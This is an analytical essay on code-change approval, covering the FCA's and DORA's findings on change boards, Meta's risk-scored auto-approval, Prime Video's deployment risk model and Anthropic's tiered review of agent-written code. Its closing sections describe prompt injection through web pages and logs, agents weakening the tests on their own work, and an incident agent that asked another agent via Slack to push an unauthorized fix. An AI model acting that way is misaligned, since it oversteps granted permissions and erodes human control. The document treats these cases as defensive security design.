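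Larger releases fail more often partly because they contain more changes. Suppose a team finishes ten changes a day and each has a 2% chance of being harmful. If the team releases each change separately, 2% of its releases fail. If it has to wait ten working days for a board, each release contains 100 changes, and the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The failure rate per release rises even though the expected number of harmful changes over the ten days is two in either case.

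A comparison of failure rates can therefore mislead if one organization counts releases and another counts individual changes. But large batches also make failures harder to fix. Engineers know where to look when a release of one change fails, but when a release of 100 changes fails, they have to search all of them for the cause. If they reverse the release, they also withdraw the 98 or so changes that were sound.

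### What the British regulator found

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, counted changes for *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), which examined how firms manage changes to their technology and what happens when those changes fail. According to Moyle, Traill and Tyndall, changes had caused 17% of the nearly 1,000 "material incidents" that firms reported to the FCA in 2019.

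The FCA analysed more than a million production changes that a sample of firms made in 2019. The average firm made about 35,000, according to FinTech Futures' *More than 90% of UK's financial firms still rely on legacy tech*. A board that met weekly and considered all of them would have faced about 670 at each meeting. The FCA's figures for change advisory boards (CABs) cover major changes. Boards approved 93% of these, and some rejected nothing all year. The FCA wrote that this "raises questions over the effectiveness of CABs as an assurance mechanism" (quoted in Johnston, 2021, *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes*).

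Johnston goes further and describes boards as "risk theatre". He was writing for Kosli, a company that sells automated change control as a replacement for them, and the approval rate does not prove his point, because a good board also approves most changes when most are sound. Imagine two boards that each consider 1,000 major changes, of which 50 are harmful. One board rejects all 50, along with 20 sound changes. The other rejects 70 changes at random and stops three or four of the harmful ones. Both approve 93%, so the only way to tell the excellent board from the useless one is to look at what happens to the changes they approve.

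In the FCA's data, changes that firms classed as major were more than twice as likely as other changes to cause an incident, according to The Full FX's *FCA Highlights Risks of Technological Change*. So the boards did not bring the risk of major changes down to that of other changes. But major changes are riskier to begin with, and nobody knows how many would have caused an incident without a board.

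A board that never rejects a change is harder to defend, though it might still prevent harm indirectly. An engineer who has to answer questions in front of senior colleagues may test a change more thoroughly, and a manager may withdraw a weak request before the meeting. The board may also ask for a better plan for reversing the change, or move the release away from a busy trading day, before approving it. A count of rejections doesn't include these effects, but a firm could look for them by recording how often requests change between submission and approval. It could also test the board by submitting a few requests with known faults, as Reid and colleagues recommend for people who review agents.

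The FCA also found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had higher change success rates than firms with longer release cycles. This agrees with DORA, although some of the difference may come from the arithmetic of batches or from the firms' technology. Fintech and Digital Assets' *Implementing Technology Change Successes and Pitfalls in Financial Services* (2021) notes that firms making more frequent changes also used the public cloud more and relied less on old systems. A bank that runs its accounts on 40-year-old software may release rarely because each release is dangerous, and releasing every day would not make the software safer.

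The FCA found that firms with well-established governance had a higher change success rate, while heavy reliance on manual review contributed to failures, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*. Out-Law reports that the regulator found no single measure that made success more likely. Better results were associated with a combination of stronger governance, daily risk management, automation and thorough testing.

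### When a board is worth its time

Martin Fowler, a software developer who wrote a foreword to *Accelerate*, said he would have more confidence in its results once other teams had confirmed them with different methods. Another team, at the research firm Forrester, has since studied change management, but it also used a survey. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that effective change management correlated strongly with availability (how reliably systems stay up), but that sending every change to a board did not correlate with availability, business results or the change failure rate.

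Forrester's positive finding is the weaker of the two because respondents may have rated the effectiveness of their own change management, and those whose systems rarely failed would have had good reason to rate it effective. The finding about sending everything to a board is less open to this objection because it concerns what organizations do, and it matches DORA's finding. Forrester also rejects the common claim that *Accelerate* disproved change management. It argues that the book tested whether approval should be central or local, and that any team that tracks its failed changes already has a change process.

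Sending every change to a board works badly partly because of the time it takes. In the invented company from the worked example, the average production change carries an expected loss of $1,000, and a colleague's review avoids $16.67 of loss a minute. A board of eight people that discusses each change for ten minutes uses 80 minutes of staff time. Even if the board caught every harmful change, it would avoid only $12.50 of loss per minute of staff time. If it caught one in ten, which is perhaps more realistic for people who have not read the code, it would avoid $1.25.

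A board does better on problems that no single reviewer can see, such as two teams planning to change connected systems on the same night. DORA proposes that boards keep this work by helping teams notify and coordinate with one another. They should also improve the approval process and decide when to accept more risk in order to release sooner. DORA warns against treating all changes alike and recommends flagging high-risk ones early for extra scrutiny. That is compatible with its finding that outside approval of high-risk changes had no measurable benefit, because people who know the system can provide the scrutiny.

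DORA, Forrester and the FCA did not run randomized trials, so they offer much stronger evidence that boards are slow than that boards fail to prevent harm. A firm could test whether its own board prevents losses by sending a random half of its eligible changes to the board, giving the other half a second peer review, and comparing the damage.

### Stability since the arrival of AI

More recently, DORA has studied how AI use relates to delivery. Encore's *State of AI Native Delivery 2026* (2026) reports that in DORA's 2024 survey, each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% fall in throughput (how much a team delivers) and a 7.2% fall in stability. In the 2025 survey, which had nearly 5,000 respondents, AI use was associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development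 Report*, 2025).

Google Cloud (2025) explains that AI speeds up coding, which exposes weaknesses later in the process. Without strong automated tests, good version control and fast feedback, more changes lead to instability. Sev (2026) draws on the 2025 report in *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there* to recommend working in small batches and keeping reliable ways to reverse changes, because AI makes it tempting to produce huge blocks of code at once.

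As with boards, these correlations don't establish a cause. Pressure to ship may lead a company both to adopt AI and to neglect its tests. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, expected stability to lag. He told TechTarget that there is always pressure to move faster and that "stability kind of comes second".

The problem persisted in 2026. DX's *AI in engineering* (2026), from a company that measures developers' productivity, reports that AI now writes more than half of merged code and describes concerns about pull request size and failure rates. A May 2026 DORA report on the returns from AI gives a similar warning. According to DevOps Paradox's summary, *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), organizations that adopt AI without mature platforms, clear workflows and strong reviews make their existing chaos worse.

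Spotify strengthened its controls after a similar increase. According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), AI-assisted development more than doubled the number of changes the company merged each month. Spotify then reviewed its quality controls and changed its testing, its monitoring of live systems and its ability to reverse changes. Unlike a meeting, these measures can grow with the number of changes.

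### Boards, peers and agents

The case against sending every change to a board is stronger for agents than it was for people. Agents produce more changes, and someone outside the team is even less likely to understand the code when its nominal author may not fully understand it. A board may also be less effective at deterring careless work, because it will question the engineer who presents the change, who may still be careful, but not the agent that wrote it.

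The case for replacing a board with peer review is weaker than it was. In the DORA surveys of 2014 to 2017, colleagues reviewed code that people had written at human speed. In *AI is an Amplifier*, Harvey (2026) now names code review as a bottleneck that engineering leaders must move beyond. A company that abolishes its board and passes the work to peers may therefore be lengthening its longest queue. The good results of teams with no approval process are an even poorer guide, because developers on those teams wrote the code themselves and could be expected to know what it did.

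ITIL's standard change, a type of change approved in advance, is a useful precedent for letting agents act without individual review, but it relies on staff following the same approved steps each time, as when they renew a certificate. An agent that receives the same instruction twice may run different commands, so approving the type of request would not determine what the agent does. A team can instead approve a tested script and let the agent run it with a limited set of inputs.

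An engineer who asks an agent for a change and then approves it has controlled the process from end to end, even though the log shows two accounts. This defeats the purpose of segregation of duties, and having a second agent approve the change does not help if the same engineer directs both. An organization should therefore count whoever directed the agent as an author and require approval from a different person. GitHub follows this approach by not counting the requester's approval toward the required number of approvals.

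Organizations may respond to failures of agent-written code by adding an approver, as Amazon reportedly did when it required senior sign-off after outages. DORA's warning about larger batches applies even more strongly to agent-written code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* estimated that AI raised commits by a factor of 2.8. If the output of the team in the earlier example rose that much, a ten-day wait would produce a release of 280 changes instead of 100. An added approval does less damage if it covers only a few changes and the approver can answer within hours.

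## Meta: risk scores that decide which changes a person reads

Meta chooses which code changes its engineers review based mainly on the risk of each change, not on the environment. Its engineers work in one shared codebase and release from it often, so once a change lands (enters the shared code), it is already on its way to production. Meta therefore has to decide before a change lands whether a person should read it.

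*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* reports that in a year, the number of significant lines in each change landed by a person rose by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer per month rose by 51%. Together, these increases would give each developer about 3.1 times as many lines. Meta attributes more than 80% of the rise in changes to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has fallen, and some large groups have had thousands of changes waiting for review.

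Meta now lets software approve many of its safest changes and has tested adding an expert reviewer to the riskiest. Both policies depend on the same prediction of how risky a change is.

### What the Diff Risk Score predicts

The Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a change is to cause a serious production incident. Such incidents include the failure of a core feature with no workaround, and serious problems with privacy, security or billing. Engineers investigate every such incident and record its trigger, so Meta knows which past changes caused harm. Most researchers in this field have to infer that from later bug fixes.

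Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, trained a version of the risk-scoring model on 855,282 past changes, of which 0.23% had caused incidents. On such data, a model could be right more than 99% of the time by calling every change safe, so the researchers rebalanced the training examples to five harmless changes for each harmful one. They started with a language model already trained on Meta's code and past changes. They gave it each change's title, test plan and altered code, followed by a label of 1 if the change had caused an incident and 0 if not. The model learned to predict the label, and the probability it gives to "1" for a new change is the risk score.

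Meta uses the score to rank changes. A score of 0.3 does not mean a 30% chance of an incident, because one in six training examples was harmful, compared with about one in 430 real changes. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company set cut-offs for an earlier model. Engineers scored three to six months of past changes and found the value that a chosen share of them exceeded. In Meta's notation, a threshold of P20 lets through only the safest 20% of changes.

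Percentiles suit a team with a fixed number of review hours, because they make the number of flagged changes predictable. But they only rank changes against each other, so if every change became twice as likely to cause an incident, the percentiles would stay the same.

As an example of what the score is for, Meta describes flagging 10% of changes to catch 60% of those that cause incidents. If 170 of every 100,000 changes are harmful, roughly the rate in Meta's 2023 test data, the score would flag 10,000 changes, including 102 of the harmful ones. The 90,000 unflagged changes would include the other 68. A flagged change would be about 13 times as likely as an unflagged one to cause an incident, but 99% of flagged changes would be harmless.

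The published test was less favourable than that example. Abreu and colleagues ranked 181,052 later changes, associated with 305 incidents, and compared the language model with the regression Meta was using at the time. The regression used about a dozen facts, such as how many files a change touched, whether those files had been involved in earlier incidents, and how many changes the author had landed.

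| Share of changes flagged | Incidents caught by regression | Incidents caught by language model | Incidents per 1,000 changes flagged by language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 8.8 |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 7.1 |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 3.0 |

The language model's advantage was greatest among the riskiest changes. The half of changes that the regression ranked safest contained about 47 incidents, compared with 35 in the language model's safest half. A company that only wants to identify a safe half could therefore get most of the benefit from a simple model. In a second part of Meta, whose changes it had not trained on, the language model caught 39.4% of incidents by flagging 10% of changes.

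The score estimates only the chance of a serious incident, but the rule for dividing review hours also depends on the size of the loss and the chance that a reviewer would notice the problem.

### From code freezes to everyday review

Meta first developed these models to relax code freezes, periods when engineers cannot land most changes. It imposed freezes around holidays and major events, when an outage would affect more users and fewer engineers would be available to fix it. Engineers objected that a complete freeze also blocked harmless work, such as changes to internal tools.

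Meta then asked experts to list the risky parts of the codebase. Mockus and colleagues tested the list on past data and found that it would have held back 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of incidents. A regression model that held back as many changes would have caught 60.8% of incidents. The list treated every edit to a risky file alike, even one that altered only a comment, and experts had to update it by hand.

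In the winter freeze of 2023, the model held back only 16% of changes, and authors could still land some of those by giving a reason. Compared with the previous winter, 42% more changes landed and incidents fell by 52%, so incidents per change fell by about two-thirds. Letting in more safe changes could lower the rate but not the total, so something else must have improved. The model may have been better at selecting which changes to hold back, or other conditions may have differed between the two winters. There was no comparison group to separate these explanations.

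During one major event in 2024, Meta engineers landed more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked. By August 2025, Meta had 19 uses for its risk tools, including choosing tests and finding suitable reviewers. It was also developing separate models for configuration changes, another large source of incidents, but these were at an earlier stage.

A mistakenly low score matters more when Meta uses the score to approve changes automatically than during a freeze. A colleague has still reviewed any change that the score lets through during a freeze, but automatic approval can remove that review.

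### How RADAR approves a change

Meta's automatic approval system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), first sorts changes by who or what submitted them, because the source determines which checks apply.

| Source | What Meta checks about the source | Usual risk threshold | AI review of each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that makes a fixed edit | The program itself | None | No |
| Program that uses AI to write edits | The program's configuration | P20 | Yes |
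| Agent following a runbook | Its record over 60 days | P20, or P50 if trusted | Yes |
| Human author | Role, experience and on-call duty | P5 | Yes |

When a program makes a fixed edit, such as renaming a function wherever it appears, Meta approves the program once, much as a change board approves a standard change. In Meta's RACER tool, an agent follows a runbook, which is a prewritten prompt for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. At the time of the study, RACER was landing about 3,000 changes a week, 59% of them without human revisions.

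RADAR next excludes some changes regardless of their score, including changes to open-source code, to code covered by US financial reporting law, and to anything that requires additional reviews. When the author is human, it also excludes drafts, changes that somebody has already rejected, and changes that contain certain phrases or touch certain files.

Each runbook must then have a clean record over the previous 60 days: no incidents, few changes reversed or rejected by people, and enough landed changes to judge it by. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents. It also excludes those with words such as "test" in their names, so that agents do not alter the testing system without human oversight. Daily caps of 10 to 2,000 changes per runbook prevent any one runbook from flooding the queue and limit how many bad changes it can land if it suddenly goes wrong.

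The risk score comes next. Each organization within Meta can set its own threshold, and one has effectively turned the score off for automated changes and relies on the AI reviewer that follows it.

That reviewer is a language model that reads the changed code. It looks for safe kinds of edit, such as formatting, documentation, added tests and the removal of unused code, and for warning signs, such as logic errors, large structural changes and security flaws. It approves a change only if every edit falls into a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. It sends any change with a warning sign to a person.

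An approved automated change waits for a set period before it lands, and a person can still reject it during that time. After landing, it goes through the same staged rollout as other code.

If a change passes the first set of checks, its author can land it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. If it also meets stricter criteria, nobody has to review it. The author can still choose to wait for a human reviewer.

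Here are two invented changes from a trusted runbook that removes unused code. In the first, the agent deletes a function that nothing calls from an internal reporting tool. The runbook has a clean record and has not reached its daily cap, and the change touches no excluded code. Its risk score is at the 31st percentile, within the P50 threshold. The AI reviewer identifies the change as unused-code removal with a confidence of 9 out of 10. Nobody objects during the delay, and the change lands without a person reading it.

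An hour later, the agent deletes another function that looks unused but that a web page calls indirectly to check whether a visitor has logged in. The deletion is three lines long, and its score is at the 24th percentile, which rates it as safer than the first. But the AI reviewer detects a possible way around the login check, and RADAR sends the change to a person. If the AI reviewer had missed the indirect call, nothing before the delay would have stopped the change.

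If an engineer had submitted the first deletion, it would have needed a human review, because the 31st percentile is far outside P5. This difference makes some sense, because the runbook's record covers many similar edits, while an engineer's next change could be almost anything. However, an engineer may submit code that an agent wrote, and Meta acknowledges that AI assistance makes the two categories harder to distinguish.

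PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning library that began at Meta, now has a similar system called GreenLight. According to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026), an AI reviewer can approve changes from the project's own maintainers.

### Low incident rates among changes chosen for safety

By the time of Meta's study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them, or 62%. At its peak, it reviewed 25,000 a day. RADAR-reviewed changes had a third of the revert rate of other changes, and their incident rate was one-fiftieth as high.

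The denominator for both rates is all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 203,570 it did not land. Authors may have abandoned some of those, and an abandoned change cannot cause an incident. If all the incidents and reversals came from changes RADAR landed, the incident rate for those changes would be about one thirty-first of the rate for other changes, and their reversal rate would be just over half the rate for other changes.

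A more serious difficulty is that RADAR selects changes that look safe, which would probably have caused fewer incidents no matter who reviewed them. The 2023 test shows how large this selection effect can be. The half of changes that the language model ranked safest contained 35 incidents and the other half contained 270, nearly eight times as many, although Meta's ordinary process required peer review for both. RADAR also excludes sensitive code and favours simple edits, so the gap could be much wider even if its AI reviewer contributed nothing.

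Meta reports that the changes RADAR selects have one-fiftieth the incident rate of other changes. This is good evidence that RADAR picks safe changes, but it cannot establish whether human review would have made them safer. Suppose that RADAR's changes would cause two incidents per 100,000 with human review and three without it, while other changes cause 150. The ratio would be one-fiftieth even though removing human review had increased incidents among RADAR's changes by half. It would also be one-fiftieth if the AI reviewer were better than people and had reduced those incidents from four to three.

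Mockus and colleagues found that changes with more reviewers were more likely to cause incidents, as were changes to well-tested files. This is probably because experienced engineers recognize dangerous work and give it more scrutiny, but some of it still fails. Meta did not want to deploy a model that seemed to discourage review, so the team looked for other predictors that worked about as well.

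Selection can also bias the risk score. Its training data came from a company where colleagues normally reviewed changes before they landed, so it estimates how often changes cause incidents after review. A type of database edit that is often wrong when first submitted, but that reviewers nearly always correct, would rarely cause an incident and could receive a low score. That score would then help to remove the review that had made the edit safe. RADAR's limit on human rejections partly guards against this for runbooks, because it measures how often people stopped a runbook's changes, but human authors do not need an equivalent record.

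A better argument for RADAR than the ratio is that human review could have prevented only the incidents that occurred, and there appear to have been few. If other changes caused incidents at the 2023 test rate, one-fiftieth of that rate would mean about 18 incidents among the 535,290 changes. At ten minutes each, reading the 331,720 changes that RADAR landed would have taken about 55,000 hours, or some 3,000 hours per incident even if reviewers had prevented all 18. Reviewers could probably prevent more harm by spending those hours elsewhere. This estimate leaves out smaller defects that never become incidents, and the incident rate may have changed since 2023.

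Meta also had experts examine whether a human reviewer would have detected any of RADAR's incidents, and they judged that a reviewer would have missed them all. That is the right question, but the experts worked at the company that built RADAR and made their judgement after the incidents had happened.

A randomized trial could answer the question directly by sending some eligible changes to people and letting RADAR land the rest. To distinguish two incidents per 100,000 changes from three with the usual statistical standards, Meta would need nearly eight million changes, which would take more than ten months at RADAR's peak rate. Reversals are presumably more common, so counting them would give an answer sooner, although engineers sometimes reverse a change only as a precaution.

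Meta also relaxed the risk threshold from P25 to P50, after which RADAR's approval rate reached 60.31%. The company found no sign that this made the system less safe. But it reports overall ratios for all 535,290 changes, not separate rates before and after the relaxation, so incidents could have risen among the newly admitted changes without being visible in the total.

Meta reports that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", which cannot be literally true, because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. DX's *what are code reviews even for* interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, or a reduction of about 70%. If Meta instead meant that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, the reduction would be about 77%. The median time changes spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35%. Selection may also affect these figures, since simple changes tend to need less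 discussion.

Automatic approval also removes a chance for engineers to learn about one another's code. Meta considers this acceptable for now, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review, but expects that the tradeoff may change as RADAR covers more work.

### An extra reviewer for the riskiest changes

Meta has stronger evidence about high-risk changes, from a randomized trial. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues studied 15,794 changes over five weeks, all from the riskiest 5% by Diff Risk Score. Of these, 7,981 went through the ordinary review process and 7,813 were assigned to a new one.

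In the new process, software chose an additional reviewer who had recently worked with the author or the relevant files. If the author tried to land the change while it was still high-risk and no expert had approved it, a warning appeared. The author could bypass the warning by giving a reason, such as an urgent repair, or resolve it by adding a way to switch the new code off quickly if it failed.

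The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56% in relative terms, so a share of 20% under the ordinary process would become about 22% under the new one. The time from publishing a change to landing it rose by only 0.45%. Reviewers wrote 9% more long comments, and authors abandoned 13% more changes, although reviewers did not formally reject significantly more.

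The extra reviewer may not account for all of the improvement, because the new process also added a warning and the trial cannot separate their effects. Total reviewing time rose by less than 1%, which suggests that the additional person added little reading overall. The warning may have led some authors to rework or abandon their changes, which would still be useful and would take reviewers almost no time.

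The main outcome was also a model's score, not the number of incidents. An author could lower the score by fixing dangerous code, or merely by rewriting it in a way the model rates as safer. Authors in the new process published about 5% more versions of their changes, which gave the score more chances to fall below the threshold. Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that better scores may not fully translate into fewer incidents.

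An effect on incidents would have been hard to detect in a trial of this size. In the 2023 test, about 0.9% of the riskiest 5% of changes caused an incident. At that rate, each half of the trial would have had roughly 70 incidents. A 10% fall, to 63, would have been indistinguishable from chance, and the process would have had to prevent about a third of incidents to show a clear difference.

A second trial suggests that more engagement does not necessarily lower the score. Engineers had complained that the software often chose reviewers who did not know the code well. It used past reviews to predict who was likely to respond. Meta compared it with a new version that gave more weight to relevant experience, using 5,372 changes from the riskiest 2.5%. The new version's reviewers made 9.94% more comments and approved 7.77% more changes, but the share of changes that ended below the threshold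 did not differ significantly. This trial was a third as large as the first and could have missed a small effect.

### Prime Video's model for live events

Amazon's streaming service, Prime Video, faces the problem that Meta first developed its risk models to solve. It freezes all deployments during live events such as American football games, even though only about 5% of changes cause incidents. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (October 2026), Kurup, Suh and colleagues presented a model that could let safer changes through.

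Unlike Meta's regression, this model uses no information about the author. A language model measures properties of the code, such as its size and the number of branches and nested conditions, and other tools count style violations. A conventional machine-learning model then uses these measurements to predict whether the change will cause an incident. The researchers left out authors' records to protect privacy and to make the model usable on new projects. Leaving them out may also suit agent-written code, because the record of the engineer who submits the code may reveal little about its quality.

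The researchers tested the model on 2,980 past changes, of which 149 had caused incidents. It caught 78.8% of the harmful changes (about 117) and missed about 32. Of the roughly 127 changes it flagged, 92.6% were harmful. The researchers also gave the code and measurements to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, and asked it for a verdict. It caught about as many harmful changes, but only 15.7% of the changes it flagged were harmful, so it would have flagged about 740.

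The Prime Video results look far better than Meta's, but harmful changes were about 30 times as common in the Prime Video data, which makes accurate flagging easier. If the Prime Video model had the same error rates on data where only 0.17% of changes were harmful, as in Meta's test, about 29% of the changes it flagged would be harmful, down from 92.6%. Meta also trained its model on older changes and tested it on newer ones, which matches how it would be used in practice. Prime Video repeatedly split its data into ten parts without separating past from future, so its model could be trained on changes made after the ones it was tested on.

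In the Prime Video study, complexity predicted incidents much better than the number of lines changed, and removing the measures of change size made almost no difference. But in Meta's regression, the number of changed lines was among the strongest predictors. This may be partly because the Prime Video researchers averaged measurements across files, which makes a large change spread over many files look small.

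The missed changes matter most for live events. About 1.1% of the changes that the model would have cleared caused incidents, so if Prime Video deployed 100 such changes during a match, it should expect about one incident. That is fewer than the five it would expect from 100 unselected changes, but more than it would expect under the freeze. Prime Video might therefore clear only urgent changes, or set a stricter threshold for the largest events.

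Kurup and colleagues intend the model to flag changes for engineers to examine, leaving the final decision to people. Next, they plan to run it during live events without acting on its predictions. A freeze will complicate that test, because blocked changes cannot cause incidents until they deploy later, under calmer conditions.

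## Anthropic: code tiered by risk and agents that cannot deploy

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also uses the risk of a change to decide whether a person reads it, and it limits what each agent can access. Claude writes about 80% of the code the company merges, according to *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* by Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day as of September.

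The September figure looks closer to a peak than an average. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes the company's chart as showing about 17,000 changes a day early in the month and a high of 30,401 on 9 September. Even 17,000 is far too many to read. At ten minutes each, they would take about 2,800 hours a day, which is all the review time of 1,400 to 2,400 developers at the 6 to 10 hours a week each that Newman and colleagues found.

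Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* advises customers to let an agent deploy freely in development and to have a release manager authorize each production release, while staging "sits somewhere in the middle". Inside Anthropic, review depends more on which code a change touches than on the environment.

### Checks from planning to production

Before anyone writes code, an internal application compares a project's design with a public catalogue of attackers' methods and suggests protections. Once the security team trusted Claude's assessments, it let other teams approve their own projects if Claude rated the risk low enough.

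Agents then write the code on remote virtual machines that can connect only to approved destinations. An agent might read a web page with hidden instructions to send Anthropic's code to an attacker, which is called prompt injection. Even if the agent obeys, its machine cannot reach the attacker's server. Code could still leak through an approved service, so Anthropic keeps the approved list short and monitors it.

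When a pull request opens, several AI reviewers read it, each with a narrow focus and access to records of past incidents. A reviewer must write a proof that its finding is valid. Conventional scanning tools also run, and further tests check rules that must always hold, such as "user A can never read user B's data". These tests can trigger extra human review. Otherwise, Anthropic reserves human review for regulated or critical code, though some entire codebases require strict human approval. On the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lawyers judge legal risk, and domain experts read security-sensitive code and code at trust boundaries, where a system handles untrusted input (Fung, 2026, *Running an AI-native engineering org*).

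In staging, outside testers attack the system before major launches, and scanners periodically probe the running software. Anthropic is now introducing continuous AI scans in staging to find faults in how services interact. For example, each of two services may rely on the other to check a user's identity, so neither does. A reviewer who reads a change to either service may see nothing wrong, so more code review would be a poor substitute for these scans.

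In production, an alert starts an incident agent, which reads the logs, looks for the cause, writes a report and sometimes drafts a fix. The agent can only write new documents, post in company channels and read production logs. It cannot deploy its fix, which has to go through a separate system of agents and human reviewers.

The playbook lets customers' agents do slightly more. An ordinary script watches a measure such as the rate of server errors. If the measure moves one standard deviation from its usual level, the script only records the change. At two, the script starts Claude with read-only tools to diagnose the problem. At three, Claude may open a pull request or trigger a procedure that people approved in advance, such as restoring the previous release. Approving a procedure in advance resembles ITIL's standard change, and it suits a rollback because the older version has already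 run in production.

The playbook's sample gate for ordinary releases is a short script that blocks any command containing both "deploy" and "production" unless a release approval is on record. A release command missing either word would get through. The playbook's rule that automated agent jobs hold no production credentials by default is much harder to get around.

### Core code and outer layers

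Anthropic has published the most detail about the Claude Code team, which keeps its code in a separate repository. In July 2026, team members Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar explained in Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026) that the team reviews changes to the core of its code differently from changes to the outer layers. A code owner, the person responsible for a given part of the code, always reads the most critical changes to the core. Claude does the whole review for a growing share of changes to the outer layers.

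Code ownership is an established practice. At Google, each folder can list its owners, and anyone else who wants to change a file in it needs an owner's approval, according to Bhayani's *How Google Manages Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Monorepo*. Shihipar's example of code ownership at Anthropic is the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives its model. Changing one sentence of the prompt can alter how the product behaves for every user, and a compiler cannot catch a bad edit because the prompt contains no code.

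By October, the team was also sorting individual changes. A classifier reads each one and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026). Changes to some files always need a person's approval, whatever the classifier decides. These files include billing code, the auto-updater and the files that control automated tests, according to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), by a developer writing as paddo. A faulty auto-updater could be especially hard to fix, because the company would normally use it to send out the fix.

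An agent that could edit the test files could weaken the checks on its own work. Anthropic's commercial tools address the same danger. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) explains that their `/ship` command, which commits an engineer's pending work and opens a pull request, leaves out changes to files that set rules for agents. The engineer has to commit those by hand. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a tool that reads its approval policy from the repository's main version, so a pull request cannot relax the policy that applies to it. If several rules cover a change, the tool applies the strictest.

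The Claude Code team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, who can be the author, without any increase in reversals or incidents. The priority rule for dividing review hours minimizes the loss for a fixed number of hours, but the team instead sets an acceptable loss and minimizes the hours. Those hours include the time people spend repairing bad code as well as reviewing, because otherwise a team could appear to save time by letting more faults through.

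A change does not satisfy segregation of duties if its author is the only person involved, so regulated code needs a tier that requires someone else's approval.

### How a group of files loses its human reviewer

Wu said the team had spent more than six months moving towards automatic review. At first, people reviewed everything. The team then compared results by file and stopped requiring human review where Claude was catching "100% of the issues". After each incident, the team looks at the pull requests that caused it, improves the AI reviewer, and adds those pull requests to a set of tests. Later versions of the reviewer must do at least as well on these tests. The team also runs them before switching to a new model.

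Each new AI reviewer at Anthropic starts in shadow mode. It posts comments for people to approve but makes no decisions until it has earned their trust. During this time, the security team tries to slip malicious changes past it. Human reviewers spend extra time at first, because they still read the changes and must also judge the AI's comments. But the company can then compare human and AI reviewers on the same changes, which is not possible with Meta's overall incident rates.

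If the AI caught all 30 problems that people found in a group of files, its true miss rate could still be as high as 10%, because the sample is small. The same sampling bound applies to clean reviews. The comparison also leaves out any problem that both people and the AI missed, and it ends once people stop reading those files.

Anthropic then logs every automatic approval with the reasons for it, and people review a sample weighted towards risk. This puts more reviewer time where a mistake would do more harm, but it makes the overall share of harmful changes harder to calculate. Suppose, with invented figures, that software approves 10,000 changes, rating 9,000 as low-risk and 1,000 as higher-risk. People read 1% of the low-risk changes (90) and find one harmful, and 10% of the higher-risk ones (100) and find five. Six of the 190 changes they read, or 3.2%, were harmful.

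That figure differs from the failure rate for the whole group because each low-risk change in the sample represents 100 changes, while each higher-risk one represents ten. The best estimate is therefore 100 harmful low-risk changes and 50 harmful higher-risk ones, or 1.5% of all changes. By that estimate, two-thirds of the harmful changes are in the low-risk class, which reviewers hardly read. But the estimate of 100 is based on a single harmful change found in the sample, so it could easily be far off.

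Weighting by risk also depends on how accurately the classifier rates risk. In this example, a dangerous change rated as low-risk has only a 1% chance of reaching a human reviewer. A team that suspects its classifier makes such mistakes should review more low-risk changes, even though most of those reviews will find nothing.

### The incident agent that asked another agent for help

Anthropic's incident agent could post in the company's Slack channels but could not change code. After one model upgrade, it used Slack on its own initiative to ask another instance of Claude, which could write code, to push the fix. According to Clinton, a human review gate caught the attempt, as designed.

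The fix may have been good, but nobody had authorized the incident agent to change code, and it nearly gained that authority by asking. Clinton concludes that an agent's boundaries must include its access to other agents, and that security teams should define those boundaries by access and actions rather than rely on a model's instructions or on beliefs about what it can do.

A list of one agent's permissions therefore understates what it can cause to happen. To find the full extent, a security team can start with the agent's own permissions, add those of every agent that would act on its messages, then add those of every agent that these could contact, and continue until the list stops growing. In a company where all agents share one chat service and help whoever asks, every agent's list may end up including everything any of them can do.

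Attackers could exploit such a chain. Production logs often contain text that outsiders typed, such as a username or a search query, and an attacker might put an instruction in that text. The incident agent might read it and pass it on, and the coding agent might trust it because it came from a colleague's account. Cutting off the incident agent's internet access would not prevent this, since every step after the first happens inside the company.

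One remedy is for the coding agent to check the requesting agent's permissions and refuse to push code that the requester could not push itself. Anthropic still allows conversations between agents, which are now normal there. It gives each agent a single-purpose identity with the minimum permissions for its job, has agents coordinate in the same channels as people, and logs every message between them. Its security team treats agents as a kind of insider threat and raises alerts when they misbehave.

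The episode also bears on how far Anthropic can relax its tiers. A person was able to stop the fix because the change still needed human approval. In a tier that requires none, only AI reviewers would have checked it. They look for faults in the code, so they might have passed a sound fix without checking who had requested it.

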